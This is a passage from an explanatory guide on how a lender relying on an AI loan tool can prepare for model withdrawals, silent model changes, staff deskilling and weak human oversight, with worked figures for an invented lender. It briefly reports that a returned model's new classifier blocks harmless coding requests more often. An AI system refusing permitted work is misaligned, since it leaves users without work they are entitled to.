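|---|---|---|
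| Decision | Officers approve or refuse loans | – |
| Product | The supplier's lending tool | The supplier closes the tool or loses its right to the model |
| Model | The developer's general model | The developer retires, alters or suspends it |
| Cloud | The data centres that run the model | The cloud company loses the model or goes out of service |

The cloud needs its own row because a model can be available through one service but not another. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to bring it back on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible". Products also have different retirement dates from the models inside them. Custom GPTs, for example, are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task. In October OpenAI stopped affected business customers from creating new ones, and it plans to retire the existing ones, according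 to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

Some links to a supplier's model are hard to find. When OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-5.4 from Codex, it told customers to update workspace defaults, saved model settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. A scheduled task that nobody has opened for a year can still name the old model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that export controls can extend to internal tools and agents that send requests to the model automatically. The lender should therefore ask its supplier in writing which model and version the tool uses, and through which cloud.

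The evaluator then counts the decisions that depend on each link in the supply chain. Suppose the lender buys its late-payer ranking from another company, and its officers use a chatbot to summarise bank statements. Counted by product, the lender has three suppliers with one use each. If all three products run on models from the same developer, suspending that developer's service would stop them all. The count should include the loan decision once, however many tools feed it, and show which decisions would stop on the same day.

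This affects how the lender measures its fallback. If officers time themselves without the lending tool but still use the chatbot, they might take 75 minutes a file, and the lender would expect to handle about 245 files a week. Without either tool, they take 90 minutes a file and handle 205 a week.

### What an 18-day suspension would do

About 385 applications arrive at the invented lender each week. Its 10 officers work 308 hours a week between them. With the tool they can clear a file in 30 minutes if they have to, which is 615 files a week. Without it:

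- Files cleared per week: 308 ÷ 1.5 = 205.
- Growth of the backlog: 385 − 205 = 180 files a week.
- Backlog after 18 days: 180 × 18 ÷ 7 = about 460 files.
- Spare capacity when the tool returns: 615 − 385 = 230 files a week.
- Time to clear the backlog: 460 ÷ 230 = two weeks.

If officers take files in order of arrival, a trader who applies about ten days into the suspension faces the longest delay and waits about eight days more than usual. Overtime could not prevent this, because each officer would have to work 27 extra hours a week.

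The two-week recovery also depends on officers spending only 30 minutes on every file, including those with irregular accounts, which most need a careful reading. In a normal week they have 48 minutes a file, and at that pace 385 applications take all their time, so the backlog would never shrink. If officers kept 96 minutes for the fifth of files with irregular accounts and spent 30 on the rest, they would have room for only about 43 extra files a week, and the recovery would take about 11 weeks. The lender should choose between these options in advance, since a manager with 460 traders waiting will be under pressure to pick the faster one.

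### Timing a switch

To replace the tool, the lender has to agree a contract, connect the new tool to its records, test it on past files, train officers and get the decision owner's approval. Suppose this takes 12 weeks in a rehearsal. If the supplier gives less than 12 weeks' notice, the lender works without AI for the remaining weeks, and the backlog grows by 180 files a week.

The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice of the retirement of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for an older model, o3. TecAdmin puts the usual notice for generally available models in OpenAI's API at six months.

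| Notice | Example | Weeks without AI | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fable 5 | 12 | 2,160 |
| 30 days | GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 7.7 | about 1,390 |
| 76 days | Cursor, as first planned | 1.1 | about 205 |
| 90 days or more | o3 in ChatGPT, GPT-5 in the API | 0 | 0 |

The first row covers the case where the model never comes back. Fable 5 came back after 18 days, but nobody could have known on 12 June that it would. If it hadn't, a lender that waited for it would have started its 12-week switch later by however long it had waited.

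The developer notifies the supplier that a model will be shut down, but the supplier may take weeks to tell the lender, which leaves the lender less time to prepare. Once OpenAI shuts down a model in its API, requests for it return an error and are not automatically rerouted to another model. *Fine-tuned* versions, which a customer has trained further on its own data, stop working on the same day. If the supplier had fine-tuned the model on the lender's past loans, it would have to repeat that work on the replacement.

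Some customers can delay switching models when a supplier withdraws access. OpenAI lets business and education customers turn on certain older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that under the plan to withdraw from Cursor, developers could still have connected OpenAI's models with their own API keys. This option preserves access to the model but not the customer's managed arrangement with the product, so it works best for organisations with technical staff.

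### Testing the fallback

The 90-minute figure is of little use unless officers have recently worked at that pace. The lender could have two officers decide live applications without AI for a week. They would finish about 41 files, and the other eight officers would need to average 43 minutes a file instead of 48 for the team to keep up. Choosing a different pair each quarter would test eight of the ten officers in a year. This would measure only their speed, so the lender would need a separate test of whether they still judge files well.

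It also reveals practical gaps. The officers may discover that the credit agency's report reaches them only through the lending tool, or that nobody has updated the paper guidelines since the lender adopted the tool. The lender should write down who can order the switch to the fallback and which applications officers should handle first. A trader who needs money for next week's stock should probably come before one planning to buy a van in the spring.

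An older model is another possible fallback. The order of 12 June applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. A customer that had already tested an earlier Claude model could have moved back to it. An older model would not help if the developer closed or ended its contract with the lender's supplier.

### Why a changed model needs fresh validation

A supplier can replace the model behind a tool without changing the tool's interface. Fable 5 returned under the same name with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it judges dangerous. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than before. Users receive a notification, but if the user is another program, the notification may never reach the officer reading the result.

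The testing group BridgeMind said that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model's return, according to IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid*. Nobody has independently verified the result, and the new classifier targets computer security, so loan files would trigger it much less often. The finding is still a good reason for organisations to rerun their own tests instead of assuming that a model with the same name performs as it did before. Milder changes can matter too. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, also without renaming it, to write more naturally and use fewer long bullet-point lists. An officer used to finding warnings in a list could miss one in a paragraph.

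The lender can check a change to the tool using the 200 past files that its officers decided without seeing the model's recommendation. It keeps those decisions, runs both versions of the tool on the files and compares the results file by file. Suppose each version gives a wrong recommendation on 12 files, so both are 94% accurate, but only four of the errors are the same. The new version is then wrong on eight files that the old one got right, which is 4%, or 800 traders a year. Officers who had learned to watch for the old version's mistakes would not expect the new ones.

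Even if the new version makes no new mistakes on 200 files, its true rate of new mistakes could be as high as about 1.5%, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. For the lender, that would be 300 traders a year. The lender should test more files of the kinds that go wrong most often, such as those of seasonal businesses, and have officers check a larger share of recommendations in the first weeks.

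The supplier can reduce surprises by asking for a dated version of the model, which keeps the same name and date until it is retired. Using a dated version does not prevent retirement. OpenAI included the dated versions when it scheduled GPT-5's API shutdown for 11 December.

### What a price rise can cost

API prices both rise and fall. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* put the price increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at about 20%, after allowing for the newer model's lower use of *tokens*, the units of text used for billing. But in July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

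TecAdmin gives an example of a steeper price increase. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 mini with a model that costs $1 instead of $0.25 per million input tokens, and $5 instead of $2 per million output tokens. Suppose the invented lender's tool used GPT-5 mini, and each application took 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Switching to the replacement would raise the annual cost from about $330 to about $1,200, an increase too small to justify changing a lending process.

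The larger risk is that the supplier raises the price of the lending tool. Without the tool, the lender would need 19 officers again, so the supplier could in principle raise its price by almost nine officers' pay before the lender saved money by returning to manual work. If another supplier has a tested tool, that limit falls to the cost of switching. The harder it is for the lender to leave, the more the supplier can charge, a problem known as *lock-in*.

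### Contracts and the EU's exit rules

The contract should state how long the supplier must keep the service running after notice, and require the supplier to pass on any notice it receives from the model's developer. The contract should cover changes to the model as well as its withdrawal. On exit, the lender needs its data back in a usable format, including past recommendations, settings and the log of officers' overrides, to test a replacement.

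The law requires such terms for much of the EU's financial sector. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and others, though a lender that takes no deposits may fall outside it. DORA requires a firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. Its strictest rules concern services that support a *critical or important function*, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. Loan decisions would very probably count as such a function for a bank that lends.

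For such a service, the firm must have an exit plan that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its legal duties or harming its clients. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must require the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period.

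DORA's concentration rules require a firm to consider, before it signs a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm would hold several contracts for critical functions with that supplier or closely connected ones. The firm must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using a different supplier. If the supplier subcontracts, the firm must consider the risks of a long or complex chain of subcontractors. DORA sets no numerical limit on concentration, so a firm may still use one supplier for everything if it can justify the choice.

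EU supervisors also directly oversee the technology companies they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank rents an OpenAI or Anthropic model through one of those clouds, its cloud supplier is under direct oversight, but the developer that decides when to retire the model is not on the list.

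Customers outside finance have less protection. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers with two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules don't protect customers whose supplier ends the service. Cursor's developers were relying on a notice period in a contract they had never seen. It is also not settled whether access to a model through an API counts as a cloud service under the EU rules.

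Even a good contract cannot always keep a model available. A transition clause could not have done so for Fable 5, because Anthropic had to obey the government's order immediately.

### Choosing what to pay for

If the invented lender had a second supplier's tool connected and tested, and could switch to it in three days, the backlog would be about 80 files instead of 460. The lender would have to pay for a second contract and connection, and validate both tools whenever either changes. It could use its officers' same 200 blind decisions to validate both. The second tool would need to use a different developer's model, and preferably a different cloud, because otherwise one suspension could stop both.

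An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters an organisation can download and run itself. Nobody can switch off the lender's copy or change it unannounced. The lender would need computing capacity, security updates and someone to maintain the system. If that required half of one engineer's time, it would take 800 hours a year whether or not a suspension happened. Political risk also remains. Cursor built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and has told US congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that the committees proposed banning such models from federal systems and contracts, and found that the United States had no open model that matched them on price and performance.

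Each additional officer can decide about 20 files a week without AI. With 14 officers, an 18-day suspension would leave a backlog of about 250 files. Paying four extra salaries a year is an expensive way to avoid 210 delayed decisions. The extra officers are easier to justify if the lender also wants them to spend longer checking recommendations, because it gets that benefit every week.

If the lender accepts the risk, it can simply wait for the tool to return before choosing which customers to mail about a new product. For loans, accepting the risk costs nothing until a suspension begins, and then the traders bear most of the cost. A permanent withdrawal would be much more expensive, since the lender would have to recruit and train nine people while the queue grew by 180 files a week.

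For its loan decision, the invented lender should pay for a second tool that runs on another developer's model, and test its officers without AI each quarter. A 90-day transition clause would cover the 12 weeks it needs to switch suppliers, with six days to spare. If its supplier refuses that clause, the lender needs to have the second tool running before signing the contract.

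## Loss of the skill to decide without AI

The invented lender's quarterly fallback test measures only how fast its officers work. Officers who mostly read a recommendation and agree with it get less practice at weighing a trader's accounts themselves. They need that judgement during a suspension, and also on ordinary days to notice when a recommendation is wrong.

An experienced officer can lose the skill of deciding without AI, which researchers call *deskilling*. A new officer who has always worked with the tool may never gain that skill (*never-skilling*). The organisation can also forget the reasons for its decisions. For example, the invented lender treats a gap in trading of more than two months as a sign of irregular accounts. If the officers who chose two months leave without explaining why, nobody will know when the rule has stopped making sense.

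*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says deskilling is the easiest of these to detect because a person's results can be compared with their earlier ones. A new loan officer has no earlier results, so the lender would have to compare her with recruits who had reached the same stage before it introduced the tool.

### The colonoscopy studies

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured this rate at four Polish centres for about three months before and three months after the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI only on certain dates,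 so the same doctors still did some procedures without it.

The comparison included only colonoscopies done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall. Several things did change:

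- **Patients.** The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and included more men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained.
- **Workload.** Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.
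- **Starting point.** The centres with the highest initial rates fell the most. Some of that may be chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds an objection from the published replies that two other measures did not fall significantly. The objection is stronger for the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, because it hardly changed. The number of adenomas per procedure fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the relative fall in the main measure and narrowly missed statistical significance.

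The doctors' detection rate with the AI in the later period was 25.3%. That is higher than their unaided rate in the same months but lower than their unaided rate before the AI was introduced, although the second difference was not statistically significant. An organisation that compares aided staff only with today's unaided staff may therefore credit the AI with a gain that partly reflects staff getting worse at working without it.

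A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
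|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The inexperienced doctors also had roughly 17 more months of practice by the last period, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

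Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were alternating between aided and unaided procedures when measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI. The drop might therefore be a loss of attention that disappears once doctors stop using the AI. That would reassure a lender facing a long suspension of its AI tool, but not one whose officers use the tool every day and have to catch its mistakes.

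Two other studies are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues, whom the Norwegian paper cites, found that unaided detection held steady over three years, although doctors may have improved with practice. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later procedures, but the study included only six doctors.

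### Experiments with AI help

Experiments can show cause more clearly because researchers decide at random who gets the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of problems, removed it without warning, and compared their next three answers with those of people who had worked alone throughout.

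| Task | Participants analysed | Correct after using AI | Correct without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap was 6 points instead of 17.

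How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may come from the kind of people who ask for hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, similarly found that people who requested AI help did worse once it was gone.

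These tests came minutes after people lost access to the AI, and participants in Liu's experiments earned the same however many answers they got right. Some of the drop may therefore come from reduced effort, and nobody knows whether the drop would have lasted until the next day.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on finding and explaining errors in code, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

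Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns of behaviour. The three groups that stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking for explanations, had average scores of 65% to 86%, while the other three had averages of 24% to 39%. These averages are rough because the six groups had only about 26 people in total.

The design of the AI can also affect whether people lose the skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. Pupils given an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher in practice, but in a later exam without AI they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. An AI tutor that guided pupils without giving them the solution raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower their exam scores.

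Other results suggest that using AI does not always erode skill. In a trial by Karny and colleagues, reviewed in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people did better with AI and no worse afterwards, though they learned nothing extra. Tsipursky mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees seem to have kept what AI helped them learn. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 users of the coding site GitHub around the time Italy banned ChatGPT. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code after losing access, so the AI had evidently been getting in the way of skills they still had.

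Together, the experiments are fairly strong evidence that people learn less when AI gives them answers. They are much weaker evidence of how several years of using a tool would affect an experienced loan officer, because none of them lasted nearly that long.

### New staff and lost reasons

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on software development, describes a *skill pipeline problem*, in which AI most easily automates the routine work that beginners learn from. The harm appears late, because an organisation would not expect a developer who learned badly in 2025 to do senior work until 2030 or later.

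At the invented lender, a new officer learns what normal accounts look like by working on steady files. If she does this by approving the tool's recommendations, she may struggle with cases like the trader whose shop flooded. The lender might not find out until its older officers have retired and can no longer teach her.

The clearest case of a whole organisation losing a skill is an accounting company studied by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018). It stopped using software that had automated its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks property and equipment and their falling value. The accountants had relied on the software for more than a decade, according to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that they could no longer do the work themselves, which caused major problems for clients.

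*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) explains the loss as a loop. Reliance on automation makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to their work, to keeping up their skills and to checking the output. As their skill declines, they rely on the software more. According to the paper, workers and managers may both fail to notice. A case study like this can show how skill is lost but not how often.

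Asking staff is probably not a reliable way for an organisation to find out whether it has lost the skill to decide without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Is AI deskilling you?* (The News International) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 70 executives, half of whom thought that critical skills were eroding in their organisations. Only one company in ten had a plan for it. These surveys measure concern, and an organisation where nobody is concerned may have lost just as much skill.

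AI can also encourage people to write down what they know. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that some were turning unwritten know-how into instructions and standards for their AI tools. The invented lender could likewise ask its officers to record the reason for each lending rule. It could then test the notes by having a new officer use them to explain why the two-month rule exists and describe a trader for whom the rule would lead to the wrong decision.

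### Testing unaided accuracy

The way to find out whether staff are losing skill is to test them without AI before the organisation adopts it, and then again at intervals. The invented lender would need to:

1. Collect past files and agree the right answer for each before the tool arrives. Repayment records settle some approvals. For refusals, where there is no loan to repay, several senior officers can judge each file separately and discuss the ones they disagree on.
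2. Have officers decide the files with no recommendation, AI summary or chatbot.
3. Repeat the test every year or two on files of similar difficulty.
4. Compare the same people over time, and report experienced and new officers separately.

Agreeing the answers early matters because using the tool may change the senior officers' judgement. It is also important to compare the same people, because the lender cut its team from 19 to 10. If it kept its best officers, the average score could rise even if each of them had become worse.

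If the lender already uses the tool, it can have the panel grade decisions that its current officers made before it adopted the tool. This gives only a rough baseline, since the old files may have been easier or harder than today's.

The files used to test reviewers must include both good and bad applications. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), every document was forged, and three people with lending experience raised a supported concern about only 10.6% of those they saw. A reviewer who was suspicious of everything would have scored perfectly. Each person also saw a different set, so a low score could mean either a weak reviewer or a difficult set.

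The test also needs to be large. Suppose the lender's officers were right on 81% of files before the tool, and their true accuracy has since fallen to 76%. The lender wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% *power*) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two separate sets of cases uses 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% power:

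(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.81 × 0.19 + 0.76 × 0.24) ÷ 0.05² = about 1,055 files in each test

With 50 files, the officers would on average get 40 or 41 right in the first test and 38 in the second. Chance alone often produces a difference of two or three files, so the lender would detect the fall only about 9% of the time. The table shows the smallest fall that each size of test would detect with 80% power, and the officer time the test would take at 90 minutes a file without AI.

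| Files in each test | Smallest fall it would usually detect | Officer time per test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 points | 75 hours |
| 200 | 12 points | 300 hours |
| 500 | 7 points | 750 hours |
| 1,055 | 5 points | about 1,580 hours |

The largest test would need about 106 files from each of the 10 officers, which adds up to almost a full working year for one officer. If the team had five experienced and five new officers, each group would decide about 530 files, enough to detect a fall in accuracy of about seven points. The lender should not use the results to rank individuals, because with 106 files each, a ten-point fall in one officer's accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

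Using the same files in both tests can reduce the number of files needed. If officers go from right to wrong on 10% of the files and from wrong to right on 5%, accuracy still falls by five points, but the lender would need only about 470 files to detect the fall. This reduction depends on officers judging most files the same way both times, and it disappears if they remember the answers. Leaving two years between the tests would make that less likely.

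If the tool were suspended, the officers would clear about 205 files a week, so a five-point fall in accuracy would mean about 10 more wrong decisions a week. A lender that cannot test enough files to detect a fall of this size should say so in its decision record, and should not report "no loss of skill" based on 50 files.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost at the invented lender | Evidence that it protects skill |
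|---|---|---|
| Decide a share of cases without AI | About 570 extra hours a year for one AI-free week per officer each quarter | Weak and mixed |
| Record a judgement before seeing the AI's output | Little extra time on irregular files, too slow for every file | Indirect |
| Train on hard cases with feedback | 160 hours a year for half a day per officer each quarter, plus preparation | Some from students, little from experienced staff |

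An executive at Boston Consulting Group recommends the AI-free week, according to The News International, but the article gives no evidence that it works. At the lender it would cover about 820 files a year, 4% of the total. The Polish study is a reason for caution, because its doctors still did 47% of their procedures without AI after the AI was introduced. If the AI caused the fall in detection, doing almost half the work unaided was not enough to prevent it. An AI-free week might still help new officers, who need to learn the work. If the panel grades them, the same 820 files could also make up most of a yearly accuracy test.

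Recording a judgement first makes the officer think through the file before the tool can influence her. Researchers often use this set-up to study how advice affects people's decisions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged loan applications alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. These experiments don't test whether the habit preserves skill over time. The results on hints and engaged use suggest that it could help, since the officer still does the thinking.

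The extra time needed depends on which files the lender chooses. Its officers cannot judge all 385 applications a week unaided, because they can clear only 205 that way. But if the lender already sets aside 96 minutes for each irregular file, most of that time can go to an unaided judgement. Some irregular files will take longer than the 90-minute average, so the lender should expect some overrun.

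Training on hard cases takes 160 hours a year plus preparation, while the AI-free weeks take about 570 hours, and the lender can choose the files where officers' judgement matters most. Shen and Tamkin think that their control group learned more because it ran into errors and solved them alone, which supports giving officers difficult files to work through before they see the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less work to AI when feedback made them think about how they used it. Neither that study nor earlier work on guided assistance has shown people ending up better than those who never used AI.

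The lender should start by having officers record their own judgement on irregular files before they see the AI's output, and by training them on hard cases. It should also have each new officer work without AI for several months on steady files, where a slower pace does the least harm to traders. The AI-free weeks are worth running if the lender also uses them as its accuracy test.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

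Organisations have always let some skills go. Loan officers, for example, no longer need to practise long division. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen argues that giving up obsolete skills is necessary to benefit from automation. Losing a skill becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to take over if the automation fails.

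By that standard, officers at the fictional lender can forget how to add up a trader's monthly income by hand, because a calculator or spreadsheet can do it without the AI supplier and anyone can check the result. They still need to be able to tell a failing business from a sound one that had a bad spring, because they sign the refusals and nobody else checks them.

Harder cases fall in between. If the lender has a tested second tool from another developer, it has less need of officers who can decide 205 files a week unaided, and could let their speed decline. It would still need officers with enough judgement to notice when either tool is wrong, and to decide which is right when the two disagree.

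The time it takes to rebuild a skill matters too. The lender can let a task lapse if a new officer can learn it in a fortnight, because it can retrain people when necessary. But if the skill takes three years of experience, the lender would have to start rebuilding it long before knowing it was needed. Before letting such a skill go, the decision owner should know who could still teach it and when that person is likely to leave.

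## Testing whether people control the decision

A loan officer who judges files well without AI may still have little effect on the outcome. She may lack the time to read the accounts, or expect trouble if she goes against the AI's recommendation. To find out whether its officers control loan decisions, the invented lender has to check whether they have what they need to change an outcome, and then measure how often they overrule the AI when it is wrong.

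### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risk from an AI system:

- *Causal power*: she can change the system's output or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the case to see that something is wrong and what would put it right.
- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out, which someone bored or exhausted may not manage.
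- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to prevent the harm.

How fully each condition must be met depends on the decision. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas a student admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the system's ranking. Competence isn't one of the four conditions, but Sterz and colleagues doubt that anyone could meet them without it. For the lender, the conditions translate into five things an evaluator can check.

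| What the reviewer needs | What to check at the invented lender |
|---|---|
| Authority | An officer can change "refuse" to "approve" without a manager's consent |
| Information | The officer sees the trader's accounts as well as the AI's summary of them |
| Time | Staffing allows enough minutes per file to read the accounts |
| Competence | Officers do well on past files without AI, and have practised on wrong recommendations |
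| No penalty for disagreeing | Overriding takes no more paperwork than agreeing, and targets don't reward speed alone |

An organisation can let staff override an algorithm without giving them what they need to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that advisers had too much work and too little training, and that the system presented its results in a way that made it hard to tell whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

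Even a small penalty for disagreeing with the AI can matter. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they can justify changing it. If the invented lender wants written reasons, it should ask for them on a random sample of files, whether or not the officer agreed with the AI.

Loan officers may also follow what they believe their employer wants. The EDPS describes an EU study in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals received recommendations from either an AI system designed to limit bias or one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Even loan officers with authority and time could therefore approve unfair refusals.

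When officers miss an error, the evaluator needs to know where the process broke down. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate noticing a problem from acting on it. Take the trader whose shop flooded:

- If the AI's summary omits the flood and the officer sees nothing else, the information is *unavailable*.
- If a bank statement shows the insurance payment and she overlooks it, *detection* has failed.
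- If she sees the payment and takes it for ordinary income, *interpretation* has failed.
- If she understands what happened but lacks permission to change the outcome, she lacks the *capability* to intervene.
- If the refusal letters have already gone out, intervention is no longer *feasible*.

Training could help with detection and interpretation. The other three faults need a change to the software, the officer's permissions or the timetable.

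### Auditing 1,000 loan decisions

To measure control, the invented lender audits 1,000 applications. An officer reads each one without AI and records "approve" or "refuse". She then sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision. A panel of senior officers, who see neither her answers nor the AI's, agrees on the correct decision.

| | Cases | What officers did after seeing the recommendation | Right in the end |
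|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 750 | Kept their answer | 750 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | Switched to the AI's answer in 120 | 120 |
| Only the officer right | 60 | Held firm in 15 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 40 | Kept their answer | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 885 |

The results follow from the table:

- Officers without the AI: 750 + 60 = 810 right, or 81%.
- The AI without officers: 750 + 150 = 900 right, or 90%.
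- Final decisions: 885 right, or 88.5%.
- Override rate: 30 + 15 = 45 cases, or 4.5%.
- Correct overrides: 15 of 45, or one in three.

The AI raised the officers' accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Following every recommendation would have raised it by another 1.5 points, which means correct decisions for 300 more traders a year. Because each decision has only two possible answers, an override either corrects an AI mistake or creates a new one, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. Of the officers' overrides, 15 were correct and 30 were wrong. If overrides were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

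Officers often over-relied on the AI, accepting its answer in 85 of the 100 cases where it was wrong. They would have made 40 of those mistakes without it. In the other 45, the officer had the right answer but changed it after seeing the AI's recommendation. Over a year, officers would change a right answer to a wrong one in this way for 900 traders.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Both compare a reviewer's first judgement with her final one:

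- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which she switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Here it is 120 ÷ 150 = 0.80.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Here it is 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25.

A perfect reviewer switches to the AI's answer whenever it is right and keeps their own whenever it is wrong, scoring 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 and 0, and someone who ignores it scores 0 and 1, so an evaluator needs both figures. The lender's officers behaved much like people who always follow the AI. When they disagreed with it, they switched 80% of the time if it was right and 75% of the time if it was wrong, showing little sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

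Telling officers to be more sceptical might therefore achieve nothing. If they kept their original decision in 45 of the 60 cases instead of 15, accuracy would rise to 91.5%. But a general warning could also make them reject good advice, and if they switched in only 90 of the 150 cases instead of 120, accuracy would fall back to 88.5%. They need to learn which recommendations to doubt, for example by practising on files where the tool is known to have made mistakes.

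At 90 minutes a file, the first judgements in the audit take 1,500 hours, nearly a year of one officer's time. They also supply almost all the files the lender needs to test unaided accuracy, so it can run the audit and that test together. The panel can save time by grading mainly the 210 cases in which the officer and the AI first disagreed, because only those affect the reliance measures or the gap between the final decisions and the AI. Grading them would take each panel member 315 hours instead of 1,500. The lender should add some files on which the officer and the AI agreed, to hide from the panel which files are in dispute and to estimate overall accuracy.

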